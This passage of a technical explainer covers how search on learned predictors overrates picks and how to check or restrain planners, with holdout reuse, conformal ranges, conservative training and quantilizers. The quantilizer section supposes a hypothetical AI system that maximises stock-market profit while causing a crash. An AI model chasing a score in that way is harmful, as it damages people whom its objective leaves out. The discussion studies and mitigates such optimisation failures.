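| Complete table of measured values | Yes, apart from measurement noise | Yes, for options in the table | Yes, if someone made each option and tested it | No |
| Exact simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the formal statement is wrong |
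| Program execution | Yes, on the inputs tested | Yes, on the inputs tested | Yes, on the inputs tested | No, if the tests are wrong |
| Laboratory test | Yes, with repeat measurements | Yes | Yes | Only if the test measures what the user needs |
| Blind human judgement | Yes, with several judges | Partly, since people misjudge unfamiliar things | Partly, since people may rely on the same misleading sign | Partly, since approval can differ from benefit |
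| Randomised trial | Yes, with enough cases | Yes | Yes | Only if the trial records the outcome that matters, for long enough |

The problem in the last column is the hardest to fix, because even a perfect checker can test the wrong statement. Suppose a programmer who wants a program to sort lists tests only that each item in the output is no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list passes. Similarly, if the assumptions of a formal theorem contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that has no bearing on the original question. Someone who understands the goal therefore has to read the statement and check that it matches the goal, even when the checker accepts the result.

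The danger grows when a planner searches directly on the checker's verdict, because the search then favours whatever passes, including empty lists.

### A protocol

These steps apply to most kinds of planner:

1. Write down the outcome that the user wants and choose a check that measures it as directly as possible.
2. Keep the check away from the planner. Do not use it to train the predictor, tune the search or choose among finished designs.
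3. Fix the predictor, the search method, the levels of search strength and the number of cases before the first result arrives.
4. Run the planner on new cases at each level, for example with the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 proposals.
5. Include two baselines without search: a random proposal, and whatever the user would do without a planner.
6. Mix all the options in random order, and hide their origin from the people who measure them.
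7. Count every option that the planner returned, including designs that the laboratory failed to make.
8. For each level, report the predicted gain and the true gain over the baselines side by side, with error ranges.

Comparing the plan with a random proposal shows what the search adds, and comparing it with the user's usual choice shows whether planning is worthwhile at all. Planning often wasn't worthwhile in Bakshi and Bose's robot tests.

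Several levels are necessary because a comparison of two can miss a peak like the one on the Wall task.

Step 8 matters because a planner can choose a mediocre option and also overestimate its value. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) used a predictor to choose the settings of a machine-learning program, after training it only on settings from the worse half. The chosen setting had a predicted score of 0.43 but a true score of 0.34. This gap was 22% of the range of scores, and the best available setting scored higher than the chosen one by 38% of that range.

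Ma and Zhao also prove that predictions must stay out of the result. The planner may use predictions freely to decide what to try, but only true measurements may count towards a conclusion. Under that rule, a bad predictor can waste experiments but can't make a false conclusion more likely than the chosen error rate. Without the rule, a procedure can be certain to fail. For example, if it records the predictor's score for an option as a measurement, every repeat query returns the same score. The recorded values agree perfectly, so the procedure's calculated confidence keeps rising even though no experiment has been run.

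### Why the check must use the planner's picks

Measuring a random sample of options can understate how often the predictor overrates the option the planner picks, because the planner selects for high scores. Suppose the predictor badly overrates 1% of all options, and the planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 drawn at random. The chance that those 100 include at least one badly overrated option is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In the worst case, the planner picks such an option whenever there is one, so 63% of its picks are badly overrated.

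To be sure from a random sample that at most 1% of the planner's picks are overrated, the user would have to show that the predictor overrates at most one option in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 measurements without a failure. Measuring the picks directly takes about 300:

1. Draw a new pool of options.
2. Let the predictor choose the best one.
3. Measure its true value and note whether the predictor overrated it by more than a tolerance set in advance.
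4. Repeat 300 times.

If the real failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 rounds would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 rounds therefore supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

Ma and Zhao compared both checks on problems with complete tables of true values. They built one table by training a program with each of 1,728 settings, and they also used an existing table of 15,625 neural networks. In one comparison, they fitted two linear predictors by the same method. On random options, the first overrated 24.7% and the second 25.2%. When they used each predictor to pick the highest-scoring option from pools of 1,000, the first never overrated the pick by more than the tolerance, while the second always did.

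An option can be worth as much as predicted and still be a poor choice. To detect this, Ma and Zhao measured one extra random option in each round and counted how often it clearly beat the planner's pick. They compared this count with the true value lost by trusting the predictor, for each of 432 fitted predictors. With 120 rounds, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94, depending on the task and the training data. For R², a common measure of accuracy, it was as low as 0.33. The count simulates the same choice it is used to forecast, which gives it a built-in advantage but is also the reason to use it.

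### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the baseline succeeds in half of all cases, and the user wants to detect an improvement of five percentage points. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. With separate cases in each group, the required number per group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the base rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570.

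Running both methods on the same cases can reduce this number considerably, because cases in which both succeed or both fail carry no information about the difference. The last column assumes that the two methods have different outcomes in 15% of cases:

| Difference to detect | Separate cases, per group | Same cases for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,810 | 2,940 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 470 |
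| 10 points | 390 | 115 |

A simulator or a program can easily run the same case twice, but a refugee can't start a new life in two towns.

Picking the best of several measured levels of search strength also brings back the winner's curse. With 1,570 cases at each level, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If four levels are equally good, the one with the best result will look about 1.3 points better than it is, on average. A user who picks that level should measure it again on new cases.

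### Laboratory measurements

Laboratory work can also mislead. Ma and Zhao describe an automated laboratory that worked from a ranking of candidate crystals by predicted stability and reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the same evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. A check therefore also needs an independent interpretation of the measurements and a comparison with what is already known.

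Researchers can also test a planner on existing laboratory measurements. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) did this in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* for the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The shell must assemble and enclose the genetic cargo, and most modified shells fail to do so. A laboratory had measured this ability for about 8.5 million variants. The researchers held out one million, trained a neural network on the rest, and then tuned a distribution of sequences towards high predicted values at seven levels of search strength.

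To get true values without new experiments, they drew designs from that distribution but kept only those among the held-out variants. Search on the learned predictor worked by this check, since the average measured ability was higher than in the training data at all seven levels and increased with harder search. However, each round yielded several thousand measured designs at the gentlest level and sometimes fewer than ten at the hardest. Refugee placement has the same problem because few past records match an unusual recommendation, whereas new laboratory tests don't depend on such matches.

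### How a check wears out

A check loses its value when its results influence what it will later measure. For example, the organiser of a machine-learning competition keeps 4,000 yes-or-no labels secret, and contestants submit guesses and see what share they got right.

A contestant who knows nothing about the problem can climb the ranking as follows:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%, which is about half of them.
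3. For each label, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each random list is right on about 50% of the labels, give or take 0.8 points. The kept lists average 50.6%, so each of them is very slightly more likely than not to be right about any given secret label. A majority vote among 500 such lists combines these small advantages, and its expected score is

Φ(2 × 0.0063 × √500) = 61%,

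where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 submissions the score would be about 54%, and with 10,000 about 81%. On new labels, the accuracy is 50% in every case.

The 61% is about 14 standard errors above chance, so it would be highly significant on an ordinary test. That test is valid only if the guesses do not depend on the secret labels, but the contestant chose them using scores computed from those labels. In effect, the contestant is a planner and the public score is the predictor.

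Honest analysts can do the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their simulated analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 features. The features and labels are random, so no method can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst finds features that correlate with the label in the training set and keeps those that correlate the same way in the held-out set. When the analyst combined the 500 strongest features, the measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on new data.

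A test becomes less reliable whenever a planner's developers change the search after seeing the test's results. The effect is smaller if they look at the results rarely and see only limited information, such as whether a new version passed.

A check can also become outdated without anyone looking at it, because it applies to one predictor, one way of generating options and one goal. Ma and Zhao checked predictors used to choose neural networks for one set of images, then changed the goal to accuracy on two other sets. Each repeat of the check took 120 measurements, as many as the original, and all 24 repeats held up in use. They recommend a new check after any retraining or change of goal, because the old results don't show how much the change matters.

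### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to use the same held-out examples many times. An analyst can ask any question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1, such as how accurate a model is. A program called Thresholdout answers as follows:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If they differ by less than a small threshold, which includes some random noise, report the training average.
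3. Otherwise, report the held-out average with random noise added, and reduce a budget B by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose models generalise well learns only that the two averages agree. The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single held-out example, so the analyst can't reconstruct the hidden labels as the contestant did. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

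The guarantee covers all the answers together. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times. It holds even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of held-out examples must be at least of the order of

[log(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B log(log(m/β)/τ))},

where m is the number of questions. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, a large holdout can answer an enormous number of questions. The budget B is the real limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which presents a related method, points out that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out examples.

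The formula leaves out large constants. With the constants in the proof, an analyst who wants 1,000 answers accurate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, needs about 17 million held-out examples. About 530 would be enough if the analyst had fixed all 1,000 questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their simulation worked with much less noise and 10,000 held-out examples, but without the formal guarantee.

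The method protects a fixed set of past examples from overuse, but those examples may be unlike the planner's proposals. Measuring each new batch of proposals avoids both problems, provided that nobody uses the same batch to improve the predictor and then to test it.

### Error ranges for untested designs

A laboratory can rarely measure every design, so engineers also want an error range for the untested ones. Conformal prediction produces such ranges for any predictor. In its ordinary form, the engineer sets aside 99 past examples, computes the size of the predictor's error on each, and sorts the errors. The error on a new example of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The predicted value plus or minus the 90th smallest of the 99 errors therefore contains the true value with at least 90% probability.

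The planner's picks are a different kind of example. Ma and Zhao tested a version that gives a lower limit for each option's true value. The limit should be too high at most 20% of the time. It met that target for random options, but it was too high up to 99% of the time for the planner's picks. When they used the same number of measurements, 120, on the planner's picks instead, the limits were too high at most 15% of the time.

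Fannjiang and colleagues correct for the difference with weights. An example x gets the weight

w(x) = p̃(x)/p(x),

where p̃(x) is the probability that the planner proposes x and p(x) is its probability in the past data. Errors on examples that the planner would favour then count for more. The new design gets a weight as well, although its error is unknown. If that weight is more than a tenth of the total, the known errors can't support a 90% range and the range becomes infinite. With 99 examples whose weights add up to 99, this happens when the design's own weight exceeds 11. An infinite range is useless for predicting a value, but it correctly signals that the search has gone beyond what the data can support.

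This version needs examples that played no part in training. When data are scarce, a version that takes more computation can use every example for both training and calibration. For each possible value y of the new design, it adds the design to the data as if y were its measured value. It then leaves out each example in turn, retrains the predictor, and checks whether the error on the design would be unusually large. The range consists of the values that pass this check. The weights also change with each retraining, because a predictor trained on different data would have led the planner to different designs. With 96 examples and 111 possible values, this would take more than 10,000 rounds of training, although a shortcut for simple linear models reduces that to 97.

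Fannjiang and colleagues tested this version on a complete table of 8,192 fluorescent proteins whose brightness a laboratory had measured. The 90% ranges contained the true value about 90% of the time, and never more than 92.4%, so they were hardly wider than necessary. But with 96 training records and an aggressive search, many ranges covered every brightness in the table.

The ranges can show when to stop searching. For red brightness, the average predicted value rose at every level of search, but beyond a fairly gentle level, designs became less likely to have their whole range above the brightness of a natural parent protein. For blue brightness, that chance kept increasing, so harder search was worthwhile. In the gene-therapy data, more than 17% of designs had an infinite range at the hardest level, while almost none did at the first four.

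The 90% is an average over all the designs the planner might produce. It doesn't apply to a design that someone chose because its range looked promising, since that choice is another round of selection. The weights are easy to compute when the planner samples from a known formula, but for gradient ascent someone has to estimate them by running the search many times.

### Choosing the search strength before any tests

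Fannjiang and Park address a more practical question: which settings of a planner will produce a batch of designs that is good enough on average? For each setting, they estimate the batch's average true value as

(1/N) Σ f̂(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ wⱼ(yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ)).

The first sum is the average predicted value of the N designs. The second corrects this average using the predictor's errors on n held-out examples, giving more weight to examples the planner would favour. The doubly robust estimate for refugee placement has the same structure. The method then tests whether each setting's average exceeds the user's target. The test requires stronger evidence when there are more settings, because one is then more likely to pass by luck.

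On the GB1 table, the researchers compared 101 levels of search strength and allowed a 10% chance of selecting any that missed the target. When they relied on predicted values alone, they selected at least one failing level in every trial for most targets. With the corrected method, this error rate stayed below 10% for every target. The corrected method selected at least one level in every trial for a wide range of targets, but less often for the most ambitious ones.

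In a second test, on simulated RNA molecules, the researchers had to estimate the weights, and the error rate exceeded 10% for all but the easiest targets, although the failing choices missed only narrowly. A method adapted from conformal prediction had a similar guarantee but was so conservative that it never selected anything.

This kind of forecast helps a laboratory decide which designs to make, but the laboratory still needs to measure them, because the forecast relies on past examples that resemble the designs at least slightly.

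### What does holding data out cost?

Measurements used in a check can't be used to train the predictor. For a simple model whose random error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, holding out a fifth of the data increases that error by 12%, and holding out half increases it by 41%. Holding out records weakens the predictor more when they are the only ones of their kind, such as the few expensive kitchens in a small town.

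Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, explain that holding data out is hard to justify in theory because an ideal Bayesian analyst, who updates fixed prior beliefs with the data, predicts best by using all of it. This argument fails when analysts adjust their models after seeing the data, because the reported fit no longer measures how credible a model is.

In their example, a government must choose between two economists' models of how a subsidy affects school attendance. The economists' reward depends on how well their models fit. Seeing all the data gives them an incentive to adjust their models until the fit looks excellent, while having to predict unseen data gives them an incentive to report what they really believe. In a simulation with 1,000 households, holding out half of the data gave the government the best predictions, and using no holdout was much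 worse. The best share to hold out depends on the assumptions of a deliberately simple model, but the reason for the holdout applies to planners too, since a search adjusts its choice to the predictor far more thoroughly than an economist adjusts a model to data.

Fannjiang and Park's experiment on GB1 gives some direct evidence about the trade-off. The prediction-only method trained its predictor on 10,000 proteins. The corrected method trained on 5,000 and held out the other 5,000, yet it was far better at avoiding settings that missed the target. The experiment did not measure how much the larger training set might have improved the designs themselves.

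The check can require many more measurements than the training. On one simulated problem, Ma and Zhao needed about 600 measurements to train a good enough predictor and 6,742 to certify its choices from pools of 100. The certificate guaranteed that the planner's pick would be clearly worse than the best option in its pool at most 10% of the time. A more modest guarantee, that most picks exceed a fixed standard, takes far fewer measurements. For the 15,625 neural networks, they used 200 measurements for training and 120 for the check. After that, finding and confirming a network in the top 1% took about four measurements, compared with about 100 by random choice. To find 100 such networks, random choice would take 14 times as many measurements as the planner, including those used for training and the check. A search method that learns from each measurement would be a stronger baseline than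 random choice.

After the check, a user can recover the held-out data by retraining on everything. This is sensible in Schorfheide and Wolpin's example, where the holdout serves only to choose between two models and the economist whose model is chosen then re-estimates it on all the data. Retraining is riskier for a planner. Ma and Zhao's two linear predictors were built by the same method, but only one was safe to search on, so checking that one did not show whether the other was safe. A retrained predictor probably makes smaller errors on average, but the user still has to measure a new batch of its picks before relying on it.

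## Can the planner be kept from exploiting the predictor?

Measuring the planner's picks can reveal exploitation, but only after the planner has chosen. Researchers have tried to prevent it by making the predictor more cautious, keeping the search close to the training data, searching less hard, or improving the data in the regions the search reaches. Each approach has worked on some tasks and failed on others.

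Kim and colleagues divide the methods for design from past data into two overlapping groups. One group tries to build predictors that stay reliable beyond the records. The other uses generative models, which learn what recorded designs look like and produce new ones. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | goal) ∝ p(x) × p(goal | x).

Here p(x) is the generative model's estimate of how plausible design x is, and p(goal | x) is the predictor's estimate of the chance that x meets the goal. Plain gradient ascent leaves out p(x), so it does not favor plausible designs.

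### Conservative training

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the predictor to give low values to the designs that a planner would otherwise exploit. During training, a program repeatedly takes a record and climbs the current predictor from there for 50 steps of gradient ascent. The training loss is

½ E_records[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α (E_climbs[f̂(x)] − E_records[f̂(x)]).

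The squared error keeps predictions close to the measured values. The bracket is the average predicted gain from a climb, and training shrinks it by lowering predictions at the ends of the climbs and raising them at the records. If training didn't also raise predictions at the records, it could reduce the penalty by lowering every prediction. After training, the planner starts from the best record and takes 50 steps, as the training climbs did, so it stays roughly within the region where training has corrected the predictor.

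The toy function f(x, y) = −x² − y², with all its records on the line y = 3, shows the effect. Let the predictor be

f̂(x, y) = −ax² − 9 + b(y − 3).

The records determine a, because x varies, but not b. A climb raises y if b is positive and lowers y if b is negative, and in both cases the penalty pushes b toward 0. Training therefore settles at b = 0, and the planner changes only x. It ends near (0, 3), where the true value is −9, whereas the uncorrected planner had reached −25 after 20 steps and was still getting worse. But the penalty would also remove a correct negative slope, so the planner can't reach the true optimum at (0, 0). A very large α also flattens the x-part, and the planner then hardly moves.

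Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the predicted values at the ends of the climbs are on average no higher than the true values. The proof assumes that the true function changes at a limited rate, and it uses an idealised model of how neural networks learn. Because the guarantee applies only to the average over many starting points, the predictor can still overrate the one design that a user builds.

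The method was among the top performers on four of seven *Design-Bench* tasks, measured by the best of 128 proposed designs. Its clearest success was on a robot controller with 5,126 weights, where it scored about 1.3 times as high in a physics simulator as the best earlier method. On TF Bind 8, it scored 0.945, slightly below plain gradient ascent's 0.977.

In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in which each method could submit only one design. On Branin, a standard test function of two variables, the conservative method was not cautious enough. It scored −3,099 on average, while the best record in the dataset scored −13. No point in the function's intended range scores below about −308, so the search must have left that range, and a simple limit on the inputs would have prevented such low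 scores. On TF Bind 8, the method's design was no better than the best record, so the method was too cautious there.

### Penalties for disagreement

An ensemble is a set of predictors that differ in their random starting values and sometimes in their training records. A pessimistic planner can maximise

f̄(x) − βs(x),

where f̄(x) is the average prediction, s(x) is the spread of the predictions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. It can also use the lowest prediction in the ensemble. Either rule assumes that the predictors disagree where they are wrong.

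Trabucco and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on ensembles. The scores below are the best of 128 designs, graded by a complete table for TF Bind 8 and by simulators for the robots:

| | TF Bind 8 | Ant robot's body | D'Kitty robot's body | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best past record | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| One predictor | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
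| Lowest prediction in an ensemble | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 1.39 |

The ensembles helped most on the controller and the Ant robot, but on the robot they still did worse than the best record. Using the lowest prediction was no better overall than using the average, even though it is more pessimistic. Much of the benefit probably comes from averaging away random errors.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the predictors share. Suppose each predictor's error is b + r, where b is shared by all of them and r comes from that predictor's own random start. The disagreement measures only r. If b has a spread of 3% of a house's price and r a spread of 1%, the disagreement is about 1%, but a typical error is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2%. Five price models trained on the same sales will all include the value of the expensive kitchen in their estimates of what the steam oven adds. Their predictions agree,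 so the penalty is small even though the planner is exploiting their shared error.

Brookes and colleagues found that searches not constrained to stay near the data went wrong whether the predictor was a single network or an ensemble of five or 20. Yu, Kumar and colleagues warn in *COMBO*, a method for learning to act from recorded experience, that uncertainty estimates from deep networks can be unreliable, as they were in Bakshi and Bose's robot tests.

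### Adaptive sampling

The method that Brookes and colleagues propose, conditioning by adaptive sampling, ties the search to a generative model of the past designs. Let p₀(x) be the probability that this model gives to design x. The search has its own distribution, q(x), which starts out equal to p₀. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of designs from q.
2. Set a threshold γ at a high percentile of their predicted values.
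3. Give each design the weight [p₀(x)/q(x)] × P(y ≥ γ | x), where the probability comes from the predictor.
4. Fit a new q to the weighted designs.

The ratio p₀/q distinguishes this method from the cross-entropy method, which refits to its best samples without reference to the original model. If the search proposes a design a hundred times as often as the original model would, the ratio divides that design's weight by 100. The search therefore favors designs that are both plausible and promising. For example, suppose the predictor gives a familiar design a 1% chance of reaching the threshold and a strange one a 99% chance. If the strange design is a thousand times less plausible under the original model, the method still proposes the familiar one about ten times as often.

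The method assumes that the predictor is accurate where p₀ is high and that p₀ is accurate for unusual designs. Kumar and Geng consider this demanding, because any improved design will lie in the tails of the data, where a generative model has few examples to learn from.

Brookes and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins. They fitted a model to real brightness measurements and treated its output as the truth, then trained the predictors on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth. Adaptive sampling found the brightest proteins of the eight methods they compared. The fitted model supplied both the predictors' training values and the final scores, so the scores were exact for the simulated problem but not for real proteins.

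In the later comparison by Trabucco and colleagues, adaptive sampling scored 0.88 on the simulated Ant robot's body, far above both gradient ascent and the best record. On the simulated robot controller, it scored 0.14, compared with 1.00 for the best record. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of modelling all valid designs when each design consists of thousands of numbers.

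### A critic that limits drift

Yao and colleagues use a critic, a small network that learns to give past designs higher scores than the planner's proposals. They require every proposal z to look at least as typical as the average record:

E_records[c(x)] − c(z) ≤ 0,

where c is the critic's score. To enforce this, the planner maximises

f̂(z) − λ(E_records[c(x)] − c(z)).

The planner follows only the predictor when λ is zero and mostly imitates the records when λ is very large. The algorithm tries 200 settings of λ and uses the slopes of the predictor and the critic to choose one, without new true values. It also retrains the critic during the search, because the planner could exploit a fixed critic too.

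One task was to design a molecule that scored highly for repelling water, as computed by a program that penalises large rings. Only 6.7% of the recorded molecules had any carbon ring. The predictor's typical error was 4.6 over all the molecules but 25.5 for those with at least two rings. The best molecule the planner found without the critic had two rings and a poor true score. When the critic was added, the planner's best molecule had a long chain and no rings, and it scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best recorded molecule.

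The critic combined with Bayesian optimisation (a search that models its own uncertainty) produced one design for each of eight tasks, and on six of them the design beat the best record. Three of the six were graded exactly, by a formula, a program or a complete table, and two others, GFP and UTR, were graded by learned models. The sixth task was choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin. On D'Kitty, the design scored 0.71 in the simulator, compared with 0.88 for the best record.

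The search method also matters. When Yao and colleagues attached the critic to gradient ascent, the average score on the molecule task fell from −5 to −69, even though the average rank over all the tasks improved.

### Stopping early

The simplest restraint is to search less. This helped on the Wall task, but Tian and colleagues had to execute the plans to find out which round of search gave the best ones. Brookes and colleagues see a similar problem with a rival method that gradually replaces its training examples with high-scoring proposals. The method stays near the data if it doesn't run for too long, but it has no rule for when to stop.

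### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a quantilizer, which deliberately does not choose the best-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that is scored on how much money it makes on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Leaving the crash out of the score becomes more dangerous as the system searches harder.

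A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution p over actions, such as the actions that competent people take. It ranks the actions by predicted value and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to p. Each remaining action is therefore 1/q times as likely as before. If h(x) is the harm from action x, and harm is never negative, then

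E_quantilizer[h] = Σ_top [p(x)/q] h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ_all p(x) h(x).

The inequality holds for any predictor, however inaccurate, because adding the discarded actions back can't lower the sum.

Suppose local builders have drawn up 1,000 renovation plans, and one of them removes a wall that holds up the house. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest predicted prices. In the worst case, the dangerous plan is among those 100, and the chance of picking it is 1 in 100, ten times the chance when picking at random from all 1,000. If the predictor ranked the dangerous plan first, a planner that always takes the top plan would pick it.

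The guarantee gives no protection if the trusted distribution is unsafe. If 12% of the builders' plans have dangerous wiring, and cheap wiring leaves more money for features that raise the predicted price, then the whole top tenth could be dangerous. The bound is then 10 × 12%, or 120%, which excludes nothing. Risk also adds up with repeated use. A planner with a 1% chance of causing an accident each time will cause one per hundred uses on average.

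Best-of-n sampling from the trusted distribution has a similar guarantee, because it makes no option more than n times as likely as it was under that distribution. If predicted values are normally distributed, the best of ten samples averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 1.75 with the same limit on harm.

The limit applies to benefits too. A brilliant plan that people choose once in a million times still has at least a 99.999% chance of being missed. The bound also doesn't guarantee any gain, since best-of-n selection sometimes did worse than no selection in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task.

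### Refocusing the predictor

Fannjiang and Listgarten leave the search free to move and retrain the predictor as it goes, which they call autofocusing. After each round, record i gets the weight

wᵢ = q(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ),

so records like the current proposals count for more. This is the inverse of the ratio in adaptive sampling, where it holds the search back. Autofocusing is useful when a predictor can't fit the truth everywhere but could fit it well in one region. It also needs enough records in that region, which the effective sample size measures:

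nₑ = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

If 10 of 1,000 records have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, nₑ is only about 39. The retrained predictor then depends heavily on those ten records and their measurement errors. Raising the weights to the power 0.2, as Fannjiang and Listgarten did in their main experiment, increases nₑ to about 980, but each of the ten records then counts only 2.5 times as much as each of the others.

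The tests of autofocusing used designs for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Autofocusing raised the highest such temperature found by each of the six search methods. With adaptive sampling, the share of top proposals that beat the best training record rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. The true values came from a trained tree model that had also supplied the training values, so these gains are measured exactly, but only on a simulated problem. Autofocusing did not correct a search that had gone far wrong. With CMA-ES, one of the six methods, the typical prediction error fell from about 27,500 degrees to 9,500, which is still absurdly large.

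Trabucco and colleagues did not find this gain in their comparison. Averaged over seven tasks, adaptive sampling scored 0.70 without autofocusing and 0.69 with it. On the superconductor task, which uses the same materials database and is graded by a learned judge, autofocusing lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.42. On the four tasks with exact grading, the differences were small and went in both directions.

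### Measuring between rounds

New measurements can correct an error that no reweighting of old records would reveal. In the toy example, the planner had moved from y = 3 to y = 5, where the predictor predicted −7 but a measurement gives −25. A straight line through the true values at y = 3 and y = 5 has a slope of −8 instead of +1, so the planner reverses direction. If it then moves to y = −3, the line predicts +39 and the measurement gives −9. The only parabola through the three measured points is −y², and the next search finds the true optimum.

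Kim and colleagues describe design from fixed data as a "zero-round" version of this process. A planner should try promising but uncertain options when further measurements are possible, because the results will improve the predictor, and should avoid uncertain options when no more measurements can be made. A laboratory can do both by spending its budget on informative designs and then making a cautious final choice. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, labels from the planner's own episodes helped more than any other remedy.

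### When can past data be enough?

Sometimes no planner can succeed with past data alone, even if the predictor is accurate and the problem would be easy with new measurements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible ingredients are active, and a recipe works if it contains at least one of them. Each past recipe contained a random half of the 1,000 ingredients. A recipe had about a one in a million chance of missing all 20 active ones, so 10,000 records will almost certainly all be successes. A predictor that always expects success therefore has nearly perfect test-set accuracy. But it doesn't help a user who wants a recipe with just one ingredient, and a random guess works only 2% of the time. Testing ingredients one by one would find an active one after about 50 tests on average.

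Records of single-ingredient recipes would solve this problem, but for some other problems no choice of records helps. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theorems by Balkanski, Singer and others that show this. One theorem concerns a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A predictor can learn these functions accurately on average, and an algorithm that can query them finds the minimum efficiently. But if the number of records is only polynomial in the number of variables, no algorithm that relies on the records alone can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The records show most of the function well, but not the part that determines where the minimum lies. The theorems concern specially constructed families, so they don't show that ordinary design problems are hopeless.

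Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the planner's own path is sufficient in three settings. One is a greedy planner that picks k items, one at a time, when each extra item adds less than it would have added earlier. If every predicted value on its path is within a fraction β of the truth, the planner is guaranteed a certain share of the best possible value. For k = 10, their formula gives 65% with perfect predictions, 59% with errors of up to 1%, and 30% with errors of up to 10%. For gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, what matters is the error ζ in the slope. The shortfall is at most

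(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD,

where G is the steepest true slope, D is the width of the region and T is the number of steps. More steps reduce the first term, but ζD remains.

These results explain why a predictor that is accurate on average is not enough, but a user can't check the condition from past data because it depends on true values along the search path, which nobody has measured. Qian and colleagues' method builds imitation search paths from past data and learns to generate better ones. It had the best average rank among 25 methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks. They present the theory as motivation for the method, not as proof that it works.

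### Very small datasets

Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, tested planners that knew the values of only the worst 1% of the usual records. Their method, OptBias, fits many smooth functions to these records and runs searches on each of them. It trains a predictor to match the slopes along those searches, then adjusts it to the real data. This assumes that the true function resembles the smooth ones. The table shows the best of 128 designs:

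| | Ant | D'Kitty | TF Bind 8 | RNA 1 | RNA 2 | RNA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best record with a known value | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Conservative training | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| OptBias | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

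None of these scores comes from a learned model. The last three tasks were scored by a program that calculates how RNA folds, which only approximates how real RNA behaves. OptBias ranked first among ten methods on four of the six tasks. But it had access to the other 99% of the designs, without their values, and started its search from those it rated highly. A laboratory with only a few records and no such list would probably do worse.

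Conservative training scored lower than plain gradient ascent on five of the six tasks. On TF Bind 8 it scored 0.438 in every run, nearly identical to the best value in the full set of records, which suggests that its search never improved on its starting designs.

### Choosing how cautious to be

All these methods have settings to choose, such as α, β, λ, q or the number of steps. The predicted value can't guide the choice, because relaxing a restriction never lowers the highest predicted value a planner can reach, so the least cautious setting would always be favoured. Ordinary test-set accuracy is also a poor guide. The ranking metric of Tan and colleagues worked fairly well on two tasks, but on the other three its correlation with the quality of the final design was only 0.26, 0.10 and −0.09.

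Default settings also rely on true values, which someone else has measured. Trabucco and colleagues replace α with a limit on the average predicted gain from a climb, using one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. They recommend these limits because they worked across the benchmark, but a user with a different problem can't assume they will work there. A setting can have a large effect. When Fadhel and colleagues varied how smooth the imitation functions were, OptBias's score on D'Kitty ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

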